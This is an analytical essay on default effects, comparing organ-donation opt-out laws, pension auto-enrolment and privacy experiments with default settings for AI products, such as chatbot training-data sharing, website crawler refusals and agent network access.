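Consent does not guarantee a transplant, and a measurable number of potential donors are lost along the way. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) audited 35,467 deaths in the UK in the year to March 2025. Doctors suspected brain death in 1,883 of these patients, and another 5,503 met the criteria for possible donation after the heart stops. Hospitals referred nearly all of them to the donation service.

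| | Donation after brain death | Donation after the heart stops |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who met the referral criteria | 1,883 | 5,503 |
| Hospitals referred | 99% | 93% |
| Families agreed, among those approached | 69% | 53% |
| Became donors, among those whose families agreed | 93% | 73% |

At these rates, if another 100 families agreed to donation after the heart stops, only about 73 of the patients would become donors, partly because some live too long after doctors withdraw treatment. Hospitals can also lose donors before anyone speaks to the family. They tested only 72 per cent of patients with suspected brain death, which left about 530 untested, no doubt often for good medical reasons. Changing the default does not help with this group, which is about as large as the group of 520 whose families did not support deemed consent that year.

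Spain is the main example for both sides of the argument. *Free riding and organ donation* describes Spain's presumed consent policy as the most successful and attributes a substantial rise in donation to it. Hertwig told the German parliament that what matters is infrastructure and the widespread availability of transplant coordinators, and gave Spain as his example. Coordinators look for potential donors in hospitals and make sure that a trained person approaches the family.

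The evidence favours Hertwig's view. Donation did not rise until ten years after the law, which counts against the law as the cause. Molina-Pérez and colleagues also found that the default decides at most 2 per cent of Spanish cases. If so, it cannot directly account for the rise. The law may have helped indirectly, for example by giving staff the confidence to raise the subject, but that still depended on having staff to raise it.

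The law is still relevant. Healy, in *Do Presumed Consent Laws Raise Organ Procurement Rates?*, compared 16 OECD countries and found higher procurement rates in those with presumed consent. But he pointed out that each country recovers organs within its own health system, with its own relationship between the individual, the doctors and the state. A government that adopts Spain's default without its coordinators leaves out a part of the system that decides more cases than the default does.

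### Fewer living donors

A default can also affect donations that it does not cover. People can give a kidney or part of a liver while alive, and no opt-out law presumes their consent to that. Güntürkün and colleagues estimate that the annual rate of living donation fell by 4.59 donors per million people, or 29 per cent, in the six countries that switched to opt-out, relative to those that kept opt-in. The 95 per cent interval for the fall is 0.55 to 8.63 donors per million.

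A deceased donor provides about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys, and a living donor provides one. If both of the study's average estimates were exact and every living donor gave a kidney, switching to opt-out would yield about 2 more kidneys per million people from deceased donors and 4.6 fewer from living donors. Patients also tend to live longer with a kidney from a living donor. But deceased donors provide hearts and other organs that living donors cannot, and the combined change in the number of donors was not statistically significant.

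The proposed explanation is that people who hear about an opt-out law assume it has solved the shortage. The researchers first surveyed 435 people in Germany and Austria, telling them about their own country's law and registration rate. Austrians, who live under opt-out, were more likely to think there were enough organs. They were as willing as Germans to donate to close family, but about 0.3 to 0.5 points less willing on a seven-point scale to donate to friends, distant relatives, acquaintances or strangers.

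Because Austria and Germany differ in other ways, the team then ran an experiment in which 1,721 people imagined living under an opt-in or opt-out law, with either 15 or 85 per cent of the population registered. Opt-out reduced willingness to help friends and acquaintances only when the registration rate was high. In another experiment, with 1,582 Germans, mentioning the shortage of organs made people more willing to donate to a stranger. So opt-out seems to discourage living donors mainly when people hear that the registration rate is high, and governments often promote the law by citing high rates.

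The last experiment tested a remedy on 1,225 people in Switzerland, which had voted to adopt opt-out. Participants who read that the law would not solve the organ shortage rated the future supply as less sufficient than those who read a standard description, but the two groups hardly differed in their willingness to donate. The researchers report an indirect effect, in which the information lowered confidence in the supply and people with less confidence were more willing to donate. This is weaker evidence that the remedy works than a difference in willingness between the groups would be.

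The explanation also doesn't fit the size of the fall. In the experiments, people were less willing to make altruistic donations, but not donations to close family. Güntürkün and colleagues put altruistic donations at 10 per cent of living kidney donations in the UK in 2019–20. Losing all of those donors would have reduced living kidney donation by a tenth, but it fell by 29 per cent. Unless the 10 per cent figure leaves out many gifts between friends, something else must explain most of the drop.

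The pandemic is an obvious possible explanation for the falls in living donation. They were individually significant only in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which all switched to opt-out in 2020 or 2021. The estimated loss in England is 7.41 living donors per million people, or about 420 a year in a population of about 57 million. The whole UK had between 940 and 994 living donors a year from 2021/22 to 2025/26, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. It is hard to believe that a law about dead donors caused a loss in England equal to more than 40 per cent of that total. Leaving out 2020 to 2023 gave a result in the same direction, but it also removed every year in which those three countries had the new law. It is plausible that opt-out laws discourage some living donors, but the reduction is probably much less than 29 per cent.

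### The same steps for AI settings

When a supplier turns on data sharing for everyone who has never touched the setting, nobody plays the role that relatives play in organ donation. Relatives give more weight to a signature than to presumed consent, which limits the effect of the default in hospitals. The software collects conversations whenever sharing is on, whether the user chose that setting or never changed it. Users' silence is still a reason to doubt that they agreed, but it doesn't affect what the software collects.

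For AI features, the closest equivalent to a relative is a business administrator who can override the default setting. But an administrator usually decides once, in advance, for everyone, while a family decides for one person who can no longer be asked. AI users can be asked, so a supplier who wants to know their preferences does not have to infer them from silence.

Hospitals also fail, for technical reasons, to recover organs from some consenting patients. Similarly, an AI company may filter or sample shared conversations before training on them. This reduces how much of the shared data the company uses, but not necessarily more for people who kept the default than for people who chose to share.

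Most donor registrations are never used. Network access may also go unused, though some users will need it every day. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode can block an action, much as relatives can block a donation, but it checks for danger, while relatives try to judge what the person would have wanted.

These differences matter only for people who keep whichever default they are given, since everyone else gets the same outcome either way. So pass-through is measured only among people who would keep either default, as the share whose outcome depends on which one they are given.

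Suppose 10,000 accounts each have two settings, one for data collection and one for network access. For each setting, 15 per cent of users would turn it on themselves, 5 per cent would turn it off, and 80 per cent would keep the default, so *D* is 80 percentage points for both. The remaining shares are invented for illustration. Ninety per cent of all users type something that the supplier can collect. Sixty per cent of those who would have turned on network access themselves use it, but only 10 per cent of those who keep the default do.

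| | Sharing off by default | Sharing on by default | Network off by default | Network on by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with the setting on | 1,500 | 9,500 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| Outcome among those who want it on | 1,350 | 1,350 | 900 | 900 |
| Outcome among those who keep the default | 0 | 7,200 | 0 | 800 |
| Accounts that share data or use the network | 1,350 | 8,550 | 900 | 1,700 |

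A settings page would show the same 80-point increase whether sharing or network access is turned on by default. Turning sharing on adds 7,200 accounts to the training data, or 72 points, so pass-through is 72 ÷ 80, or 90 per cent. Turning network access on adds 800 accounts that use it, or 8 points, so pass-through is 8 ÷ 80, or 10 per cent.

The 10 per cent for network access happens to be close to the rough 8 per cent from the Dutch donor data, but it is less stable. Dutch pass-through will stay low as long as families and doctors keep deciding as they do now. If the supplier updated the agent to search the web during ordinary tasks, the share of default-keepers using network access, and therefore pass-through, might rise from 10 to 70 per cent without any user changing a setting.

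## Why people keep a default and when they change it

The default effect *D* is large when most people keep whichever setting they start with. They may do so because switching takes effort, because they read the default as advice, because giving up what they already have feels like a loss, or because they never notice the setting. Predicting *D* for an AI setting requires knowing which of these reasons apply. For example, a simpler menu makes switching easier but doesn't help users who don't know it exists.

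### How much default effects vary

Default effects are large on average, but they vary too much to be "law-like", as researchers quoted in *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) called them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people. On average, opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the 38 comparisons where people answered yes or no, the average increase was about 27 percentage points, a third of the 83-point gap between the European donor registers.

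Opt-out significantly raised uptake in 46 of the 58 comparisons, made no significant difference in ten and lowered uptake in two. Chance accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in results. Most of the rest was between studies in the same article, so the same research team could get very different results from one default to the next. Effects were larger for consumer choices, which suggests that defaults in AI settings would have an above-average effect. But the type of choice and the other recorded study features explained little of the variation.

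Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results over dull ones. If anything, large effects seemed to be missing, although their test is unreliable when results vary this much. However, *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who found that published studies of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented) reported larger effects than US government nudge units did. That comparison covers nudges in general, so it doesn't provide a corrected figure for defaults.

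Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated the 2003 donor experiment with a much larger sample. Agreement was 62.5 per cent under opt-in and 73.5 per cent under opt-out, so *D* was 11 points, compared with 40 in the original. The effect is real, but 27 points now looks like a high estimate for a typical default.

### An early test on internet privacy

Eric Johnson studied online consent before he turned to organ donation. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked 277 members of an online panel whether researchers could contact them about more health surveys. When people saw an empty box beside "Notify me about more health surveys", 48.2 per cent ticked it. When the sentence began "Do NOT notify me", 96.3 per cent left the box empty and so agreed to be contacted.

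Those two formats differ in both wording and default. The other half of the sample saw the same sentences with the box already ticked, so only the default changed.

| Wording | Agreed when the default was no contact | Agreed when the default was contact | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | 48.2% | 73.8% | 25.6 points |
| "Do NOT notify me" | 69.2% | 96.3% | 27.1 points |

The default therefore accounts for about 26 points of the 48-point gap, and the wording accounts for the other 22. In a second experiment, 235 people chose between yes and no buttons, and *D* was 29 or 33 points depending on the wording. People agreed almost as often when neither button was preselected as when "yes" was, so a default of "no" lowered agreement more than a default of "yes" raised it, as in the donor experiment. The default did not have a significantly smaller effect on more experienced internet users.

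These people had already joined a survey panel and were deciding only whether to hear about more surveys. Letting a company train on private conversations is a bigger decision. The result is also fragile. When Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,920 people, 61.1 per cent agreed under opt-in and 60.5 per cent under opt-out. The wording made much more difference, with 91.7 per cent agreeing when the sentence was positive and 28.9 per cent when it was negative. Many people probably misread the negative version, which could have hidden an effect of the default. With the positive wording alone, *D* was 4.5 points. But the participants came from a website where people take surveys for pay, so most had a good reason to say yes whatever the default.

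### The effort of switching

Effort includes both the work of filling in a form and the discomfort of making a decision. The one-click donor experiment shows that paperwork can't fully explain why people keep defaults, but it may contribute. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) describes two American states that offered drivers a cheaper insurance policy with a limited right to sue. In Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default, 70 per cent kept it, while in New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, 21 per cent paid for the full one. That 49-point gap is larger than the 30-point gap in an experiment that randomly assigned people one of the two defaults. Paperwork may explain some of the extra 19 points, though the two states also differ in other ways.

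Virginia offers clearer evidence that some people avoid the decision itself. When the state required people to answer the donor question, more than 24 per cent declined to state a preference. They already had the form in front of them, so they weren't declining to avoid paperwork.

In the meta-analysis, two trained coders rated how much easier each study made it to keep the default than to leave it. Their ratings did not predict the size of the default's effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues caution that researchers have seldom deliberately varied the effort needed to leave a default, while governments sometimes vary it a great deal. Chile once let people opt out of donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

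Effort should matter less for most AI settings than for donor registration. Changing a setting in an app takes seconds and doesn't require people to think about their own death. But a user may face dozens of settings without the technical knowledge to judge them, which will lead some to put off the decision. When an agent asks for approval before each action by default, keeping the default takes more effort than changing it, because the user has to answer every prompt.

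### Defaults as recommendations

People without a firm view may take the default as advice from whoever set it. The coders in the meta-analysis rated how much each default looked like a recommendation, from 0 to 2. Each extra point was associated with a default effect 0.32 standard deviations larger, nearly half the average effect. This is a correlation based on the coders' impressions, so it is only moderate evidence. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers tested the idea more directly in a 2017 study, cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues, and found that defaults have less influence on people who distrust whoever designed the choice. Effort can't explain that result, since switching takes the same effort whether or not people trust the designer.

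For AI settings, how strongly a default works as a recommendation depends on what users think the supplier wants. A company that trains on conversations gains when users share them, so users have reason to discount a default of "on" as advice. A company that leaves a feature off by default is more believable, because it would presumably like people to use the feature. Few users can estimate the risk of prompt injection themselves, whereas most people can rely on their own beliefs about what should happen to their body. Users probably give the supplier's caution some weight, so a default of "off" for a risky capability should be a stronger recommendation than a donor default.

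### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Johnson and Goldstein found that people often described becoming a donor as both a gain in satisfaction and a loss, because they pictured a body that was no longer intact. Someone who is a donor by default would lose that satisfaction by opting out, but would also be rid of the image. If both groups give more weight to what they would lose, both will tend to keep their default.

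The cleanest evidence comes from a 2010 study in which Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel changed only what people believed the status quo to be. People found a policy more attractive when it was arbitrarily labelled the status quo. In the meta-analysis, defaults that seemed to reflect the status quo had effects 0.31 standard deviations larger, although this result weakened under a stricter statistical method. Defaults can also work when the status quo is the same for everyone. In the 2002 privacy experiment, the contact would have been new to everyone, whichever box they saw, and *D* was still about 26 points.

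Loss aversion should be weak for an AI feature that somebody has never used, and should grow with use. A programmer whose agent has looked things up online for a month gives up something visible by turning off network access. A registered donor never experiences the benefit of being on the register in the same way, and a user who turns off data sharing usually loses nothing they can see.

### Not noticing the setting

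Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 69 per cent of American internet users did not know how they had got onto email distribution lists. People like these don't know that they have a choice, so they aren't weighing effort or losses.

The experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* come closest to isolating attention, because they varied how long people had to decide while keeping the options and the effort of choosing between them the same. The default had a greater advantage when time was short, and a trivial one or none when people had longer.

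Ireland's opt-out law for organ donation took effect on 17 June 2025. *Almost 65,000 people add names to opt-out register for organ donation* (Mc Donagh, 2026) reports that 64,748 people had opted out by the end of June 2026, including 36,687 in the first ten days. In the first half of 2026, about 35 people opted out each day. Publicity may explain the early rush. It may also be that the people who objected most strongly acted at once, leaving few others who cared enough to opt out.

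The Dutch figures suggest that many objectors register a refusal only if asked. When the Netherlands changed its law in July 2020, the government wrote to adults who had not yet registered a choice. Recorded refusals rose from 2.3 million in 2020 to 4.4 million in 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Over 4 million people withhold consent for organ donation*. Recorded consents rose by only 1 million, probably because people who were willing to donate had less reason to reply. Almost a third of Dutch adults have now refused, whereas in Ireland little more than 1 per cent of the population has opted out.

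Not noticing the default should usually be a stronger reason for keeping it with AI settings than with donor registration. A new donor law makes the national news, but a supplier can add a setting in a routine update that few people read about. The exception is a setting that gets in the user's way, which data sharing never does. For example, when an agent fails at a task because it has no network access, the user notices the setting just when they want to change it.

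### A simple model of switching

Suppose that a share *a* of people notice a setting, and that a share *w* of those want the other option enough to pay the cost of switching. The share who switch is then *a* × *w*. The value of *w* depends on the starting point, so let *w*₁ be the share who would pay to turn the setting on and *w*₀ the share who would pay to turn it off. If people are equally likely to notice the setting under either default, then *i* = *a* × *w*₁, *o* = *a* × *w*₀, and

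*D* = 1 − *a*(*w*₁ + *w*₀)

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 prefer the setting on, 30 prefer it off and 20 don't care. Everyone with a preference would spend one minute changing the setting, but only half of each group would spend ten. When switching takes ten minutes, the share who would turn the setting on if it were off (*w*₁) is 0.25, and the share who would turn it off if it were on (*w*₀) is 0.15. When switching takes one minute, the shares are 0.50 and 0.30.

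| | Join when off by default (*i*) | Leave when on by default (*o*) | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% notice, switching takes ten minutes | 5% | 3% | 92 points |
| 80% notice, switching takes ten minutes | 20% | 12% | 68 points |
| 80% notice, switching takes one minute | 40% | 24% | 36 points |
| As above, and 10 of the people who didn't care now want it off | 40% | 32% | 28 points |

The effect of making a setting quicker to change is proportional to the share of people who notice it. Cutting the time from ten minutes to one lowers *D* by 32 points if 80 per cent of people notice the setting, but by only 8 points, from 92 to 84, if 20 per cent do. A supplier that simplifies a settings page without telling anyone should therefore expect little change.

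The model treats preferences as fixed, but a default that looks like a recommendation can change what people want, and loss aversion can make them less willing to leave it. Both effects would lower *w* and raise *D*. The model also assumes that people are equally likely to notice the setting however much they care about it. But people with strong views go looking for it, so the first to switch will be unusually determined.

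### How the effect fades in pension plans

Pension enrolment shows how *D* changes over several years. At one American firm that Johnson and Goldstein describe, 31 per cent of new employees saved when they had to sign up. When the firm set the default contribution at 3 per cent of pay, 86 per cent saved, so *D* was 55 points. The new default also reduced the number of people who chose to save more than 3 per cent.

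The effect on savings is much smaller in the long run. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from the first year of employment, as early research had done, gave an average increase in saving of 2.6 per cent of income, but the full long-run estimate was 0.6 per cent.

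Part of the gap closed because people the firm had not enrolled later joined or raised their contributions themselves. Choi and colleagues cite research by Choukhmane on 46 pension plans, which found that among workers who stay with their employer, automatic enrolment stops adding to total contributions after the first year. In his model, the delay comes from a switching cost of about $250. New employees gain little by joining at once, because they would lose some or all of the employer's contributions if they left early. As they stay longer, joining becomes worth more to them (*w*₁ rises, in the terms of the switching model), until it is worth the $250.

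Switching plays a smaller part in the rest of the fall. Many workers leave their jobs before they fully own their employer's contributions, and workers cash out 42 per cent of the money in their accounts when they leave. Both reduce how much enrolment adds to retirement savings.

Employees were less likely to accept automatic increases in their retirement contributions once the increases began to affect their pay. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85 per cent, but it mostly counted people who had opted out before the first increase was due. In 21 firms, Choi and colleagues found that only 43 per cent of employees took the first increase, 36 per cent the second and 29 per cent the third. Acceptance was 60 to 63 per cent in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, perhaps because the dates of the increases were less noticeable there.

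Repeated chances to notice a setting can shrink *D* even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose each person has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it on each occasion, independent of earlier occasions. After five occasions, 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵) will have noticed it at least once. If switching takes one minute, *D* falls from 84 points after the first occasion to 46 after the fifth.

But people don't always reconsider. According to Statistics Netherlands' *8.1 million adults are registered for organ donation*, 3.3 million Dutch adults were recorded as having "no objection" in both 2022 and 2025. Repeating a choice can even strengthen the default's effect. In the *Reconsidering Privacy Choices* experiment, people decided whether to log in, which would link their sensitive disclosures to their personal information. More of them logged in when that was the default, and the effect grew when they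 faced the choice again.

Pension savers can gain money by revisiting their decision. Users who need network access have a similar reason to turn it on, so *D* for that setting should shrink over time. Users have no such reason to revisit data sharing. Willis notes in *Why Not Privacy by Default?* that most consumers oppose tracking but want many of the benefits it can provide. People with such mixed feelings may well leave the setting alone for years, even without a supplier trying to steer them.

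### What people say they would do

Surveys suggest that far more people object to presumed consent than opt out of it. In the *National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices, 2019* (2020), commissioned by the US federal health agency HRSA, 34.4 per cent of 10,000 adults said they would opt out if the country presumed consent. The figure rose to 37.2 per cent in HRSA's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* (2025). In the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant had recorded 2.9 million opt-outs by March 2026, about 4 per cent of the population.

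A survey question removes two of the obstacles in the switching model, because everyone who answers has noticed the choice and saying "I would opt out" takes no effort. If Britons objected at the American survey's rate of 34 per cent, only about 12 per cent of the objectors would have opted out so far. The Netherlands asked everyone who had not yet chosen, and its refusal rate of 31 per cent is much closer to the rate in the American survey than to that in the British register.

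However, the American figure probably overstates firm objection. In the 2025 survey, 23.7 per cent of people who had already signed up as donors said they would opt out. Some may have disliked presumed consent but still wanted to donate, and others may have misunderstood the question. The results also depend on which answers a survey offers. In a 2020 survey that included "not sure", 25.7 per cent said they would opt out and 26.8 per cent were unsure, according to Research!America's *If an opt-out system, also known as presumed consent, were implemented*.

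A survey that asks users whether they would turn off data sharing would have the same limits. It could help show how many people would reject their current setting if asked, but it would greatly overestimate how many will change it.

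## Defaults for sharing data with AI developers

The closest AI counterpart to the European donor registers is a count of websites. Site owners can refuse to let AI companies train on their pages by publishing a short instruction for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. For many owners, the platform that runs their site writes this instruction. Some platforms refuse AI training unless the owner objects, and others refuse only if the owner asks, so their sites can be compared in much the same way as opt-out and opt-in countries.

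### Refusals of AI training on 3.4 million websites

In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites for such instructions in October 2026. Only 45,837, or 1.3 per cent, refused AI training, but most sites on platforms that refuse by default did refuse.

| Platform | How the refusal works | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
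| IdoSell (online shops, Poland) | On by default | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (online shops, mainly Czech and Slovak) | On by default | 60.3–67.0% |
| Cloudflare (security and delivery of web pages) | Owner turns it on | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Owner turns it on | 0.2% |

The gap between platforms ranges from 58 to 95 percentage points, depending on which ones we compare. The 83-point gap between the donor registers falls within that range.

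Lawenda compared the sites' instruction files with platforms' templates to find out who had set each refusal. He attributed a refusal to the platform if the file matched a template that refuses AI training by default, and to the owner if it matched one in which the owner has to switch the refusal on. Some files matched no template but were identical to a file on another site, which suggests a plugin or a copied list. He classed the rest as individual files, though 43 per cent of these also looked machine-generated. He established each platform's default from help pages and archived files, and in Shoptet's case by opening a trial shop, where the refusal of AI training was already selected.

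One Shoptet template accounts for 78 per cent of all Czech refusals. Without it, the share of Czech sites that refuse would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent, close to the German rate of 0.70 per cent. Adjusting for the platform each site uses shrinks the difference between the two countries from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. The national totals alone are therefore weak evidence that Czechs object to AI training much more than Germans do.

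These figures show an association, and the true effect of the defaults is probably smaller. Shop owners choose their platform, and IdoSell's customers may feel differently about AI than Cloudflare's. Lawenda also identified each platform's shops by the file that contains the refusal, so the count left out owners who had replaced that file and overstates how many keep the default.

The figure for Cloudflare is too low for a different reason. Lawenda took his list of websites from Common Crawl, an archive that AI developers use heavily for training data. Cloudflare's optional refusal blocks Common Crawl's crawler, so sites that turn it on tend to be missing from the list. In a random sample of Slovak domains, the list included about a quarter of the sites that responded, but only one of the 47 with Cloudflare's refusal. The real uptake could be several times higher than 2.1 per cent, but even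 ten times that figure would be well below Shoptet's 60 per cent.

Archived pages are better evidence that the default changed what sites declared. Shoptet's refusal appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026, and it is hard to think of a cause other than a change by the platform. The timing also makes it difficult to interpret the Shoptet figures as owners' choices. Most shops without the refusal had no instruction about AI training, and only about 1 per cent of shops expressly allowed it. It seems unlikely that a third of owners had removed the refusal within two months, so the platform may never have added it to some of those shops.

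In these cases, the default protects the person who does nothing. The company that sets it would not train on the content itself, so owners have less reason to distrust that company than chat users have to distrust a supplier that turns on sharing for its own benefit. The default may still be wrong for some owners. A small shop that wants AI assistants to recommend its products could lose visibility because of a default refusal its owner has never seen.

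Owners of prominent sites are more likely to refuse. Among the 131 German sites in the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3 per cent refused, compared with 0.70 per cent of German sites overall. Lawenda suggests that popular sites may have more resources or more valuable content, but his data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also don't show whether AI companies obey the refusals, and a refusal that crawlers ignore has a pass-through of zero.

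### How many chat users turn training off

Chatbot users, by contrast, usually have to opt out to keep their conversations out of training. In *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. All but one had used ChatGPT. The recruitment notice didn't mention privacy, so it shouldn't have attracted people especially interested in it.

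Of the 211, 61 (28.9 per cent) knew that they could opt out of training, and 15 (7.1 per cent) had done so. In the switching model, this gives

*o* = *a* × *w*₀ = 0.289 × 0.246 = 0.071

If all 15 people who opted out were among the 61 who said they knew of the option, about a quarter of those 61 had turned training off.

If all users knew how to opt out, probably fewer than a quarter would. A quarter is the rate among the 61 people who knew about the setting, and the 150 who didn't would probably opt out less often, because people who care about privacy are more likely to look for privacy settings. Malki and colleagues found that people who used several chatbots, or used one for work, were more likely to have opted out, although estimates from 15 people are very rough. If none of the 150 would opt out, the overall share would stay at 7 per cent even if everyone knew about the setting. The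 data are therefore compatible with anything from 7 to 25 per cent, before allowing for sampling error. Sampling error alone puts the figure of one quarter between about 15 and 37 per cent.

The survey can't provide a default effect *D* because it didn't include a group whose training setting was off by default. Using the opt-in rates from the 2003 donor registers (4.25 to 27.5 per cent) would give a *D* of 65 to 89 percentage points. But there is no particular reason to expect people to be as willing to join a training programme as a donor register, so the range shows only how much *D* depends on the missing opt-in rate.

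The 46 people who knew about the setting and left it alone were probably not avoiding the effort of changing it. In the same survey, 49 per cent of people knew that they could delete their chat history and 31 per cent had done it, more than 60 per cent of those who knew. Deleting a chat and turning off training each take a few clicks, but only deleting a chat makes a change that the user can see.

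### Whether users who do nothing are making a mistake

Many of these users may not mind. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 73.9 per cent were not at all or only slightly concerned about their chats being used for training. Another 9 per cent were quite or very concerned, which is close to the 7 per cent who had opted out. Three quarters had already heard that companies train on chats, so ignorance of the practice doesn't explain the low concern. Leaving the setting on is the right choice for a user who knows about training and is content with it.

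*User Privacy and Large Language Models* argues that training by default conflicts with the principle of consent, because users are unlikely to understand what they are agreeing to. The survey by Malki and colleagues partly supports this. Few participants worried about training itself, but 42 per cent were quite or very concerned that a skilled user could make a chatbot reveal other people's data and conversations. Training is one way this could happen, because a model can memorise parts of its training text. Malki and colleagues suspect that many participants thought of training as ordinary product improvement and didn't connect it with this danger.

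Low concern is therefore weak evidence either that users' agreement is informed or that they would object if they understood more. They might learn about memorisation, judge the chance of harm to be small, and still prefer to share. To find out, researchers would have to explain the risk to randomly chosen users and see whether more of them changed the real setting than users who weren't given the explanation.

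Even people who share sensitive things with chatbots may rarely opt out of training. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, studied 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant rated four of nine privacy controls, so roughly 157 people saw each one. Of those shown the training opt-out, 14 per cent had used it in their emotional conversations, while 46 per cent of those shown the option to delete a conversation had used that.

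The 14 per cent is twice the British figure, but the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the sensitivity of the conversations may not be the reason. It is still a small minority of people who talk to a commercial product about anxiety, depression and their relationships.

Participants also rated how protected they would feel if a chatbot offered each of the nine controls, and the training opt-out came last. Some didn't understand what training was, or wondered whether it affected only their own chatbot or everybody's. Others first realised from seeing the option that the company might use their conversations for training. Many doubted that the opt-out would work, and 59 participants (16.7 per cent) believed that no privacy control offered real protection.

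This distrust complicates the switching model. Users who object strongly to training may still leave it on because they think the switch does nothing. They count among those who keep the default, even though they have noticed it and don't accept it. In the British survey, 10 per cent expected a company to go on using their data after they had opted out.

Discussions among users show a similar mixture. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, analysed about 2.5 million posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit between December 2022 and July 2024. Only 1.2 per cent concerned security or privacy. Some of the people who wrote those posts adjusted their settings, some put convenience first, and some regarded the loss of their data as inevitable. The analysis can't show how common each attitude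 is among users who never post.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and others set by default

The main suppliers, including OpenAI, typically train on individuals' chats by default but not on organisations' chats. OpenAI also invites developers who build on its models to opt in to training.

Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and Pro pay but start with training turned on, so *User Privacy and Large Language Models* is not quite right to describe the defaults as a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default. Anthropic's 2025 change likewise applied to the paid Pro and Max plans as well as the free one, but not to Claude for Work, government and education customers, or developers.

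AI developers that train on users' data by default differ in whether they offer a clear way to opt out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which compares six developers based mostly on policies from May 2025, lists a way to opt out at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no clear one at Amazon or Meta. If users can't opt out, their staying in isn't evidence of inertia or preference. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers inferred its default from a notice in its chatbot that the company might use users' interactions to improve its AI models.

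Some companies also made exceptions for young people. Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, while Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 altogether. The comparison found no such exception in the policies of Amazon, Meta or OpenAI.

A setting's name, like its default, may influence what people choose. OpenAI calls its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which the researchers criticise as an attempt to make users feel guilty about turning it off. In the 2002 experiment on survey invitations, wording changed agreement by about 22 points, nearly as much as the default did. Nobody appears to have tested OpenAI's wording against a neutral label such as "Use my chats for training".

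A single switch can also control more than its label suggests. Anthropic users who allow training also let the company keep their new and resumed chats for five years, while the limit for those who refuse is 30 days. Opting out at OpenAI can require several switches. OpenAI has separate controls for voice conversations and for the extra material that the coding agent Codex can draw from a user's working environment. It warns that turning off training in ChatGPT leaves the Codex setting unchanged, so a user who believes they have opted out of everything may still be sharing some data.

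### Anthropic's switch and the missing figures

Anthropic's switch from opt-in to opt-out in 2025 could have provided the best available measurement of how defaults affect data sharing with AI developers. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms of service.

After the change, new users found the setting already on and existing users had to choose, so Anthropic must have figures for an opt-in default, an opt-out default and a required answer, all for the same product. The share of users who had turned training on before the change would give *i*, and the share of new users who turned it off would give *o*. Existing users' answers would show what people do when they have to decide, if the pop-up didn't favour one option. Johnson and Goldstein's donor experiment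 had the same three conditions, but it had 161 participants and their answers had no real consequences.

Anthropic gave no such figures when it announced the change, and no one appears to have published the share of users who stayed in or opted out. Even with those figures, the comparison would need care, because new users in late 2025 may have differed from earlier ones and press coverage may have prompted some people to opt out who would otherwise have missed the setting.

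The share matters for interpreting Anthropic's later research. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave outside researchers summaries of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from consumer users who "had opted in" to letting the company use their data. Some of those users may have answered the pop-up or turned the setting on themselves. Others probably signed up after the change and left the setting as it was. Saying that both groups opted in is ambiguous in the same way as calling an Austrian who never filed an objection a registered donor.

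### What turning the setting off does not undo

Opting out doesn't remove chats from models a company has already trained. Anthropic states this in its rules, and OpenAI promises only that new conversations will stay out of training (*How your data is used to improve model performance*).

A company can delete a conversation from its database, but anything the model has learned from it remains. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model a little at a time, over a vast amount of text, and no separate part of the model holds one person's chats. The sure way to remove the data's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but Malki and colleagues reported in 2025 that no company had put them into widespread use for large language models.

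When Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock settings page, 54 per cent correctly expected opting out to protect only future data, while 36 per cent expected it also to remove what the model had already learned. People who expect removal have less reason to opt out quickly, because they think they can undo the sharing at any time.

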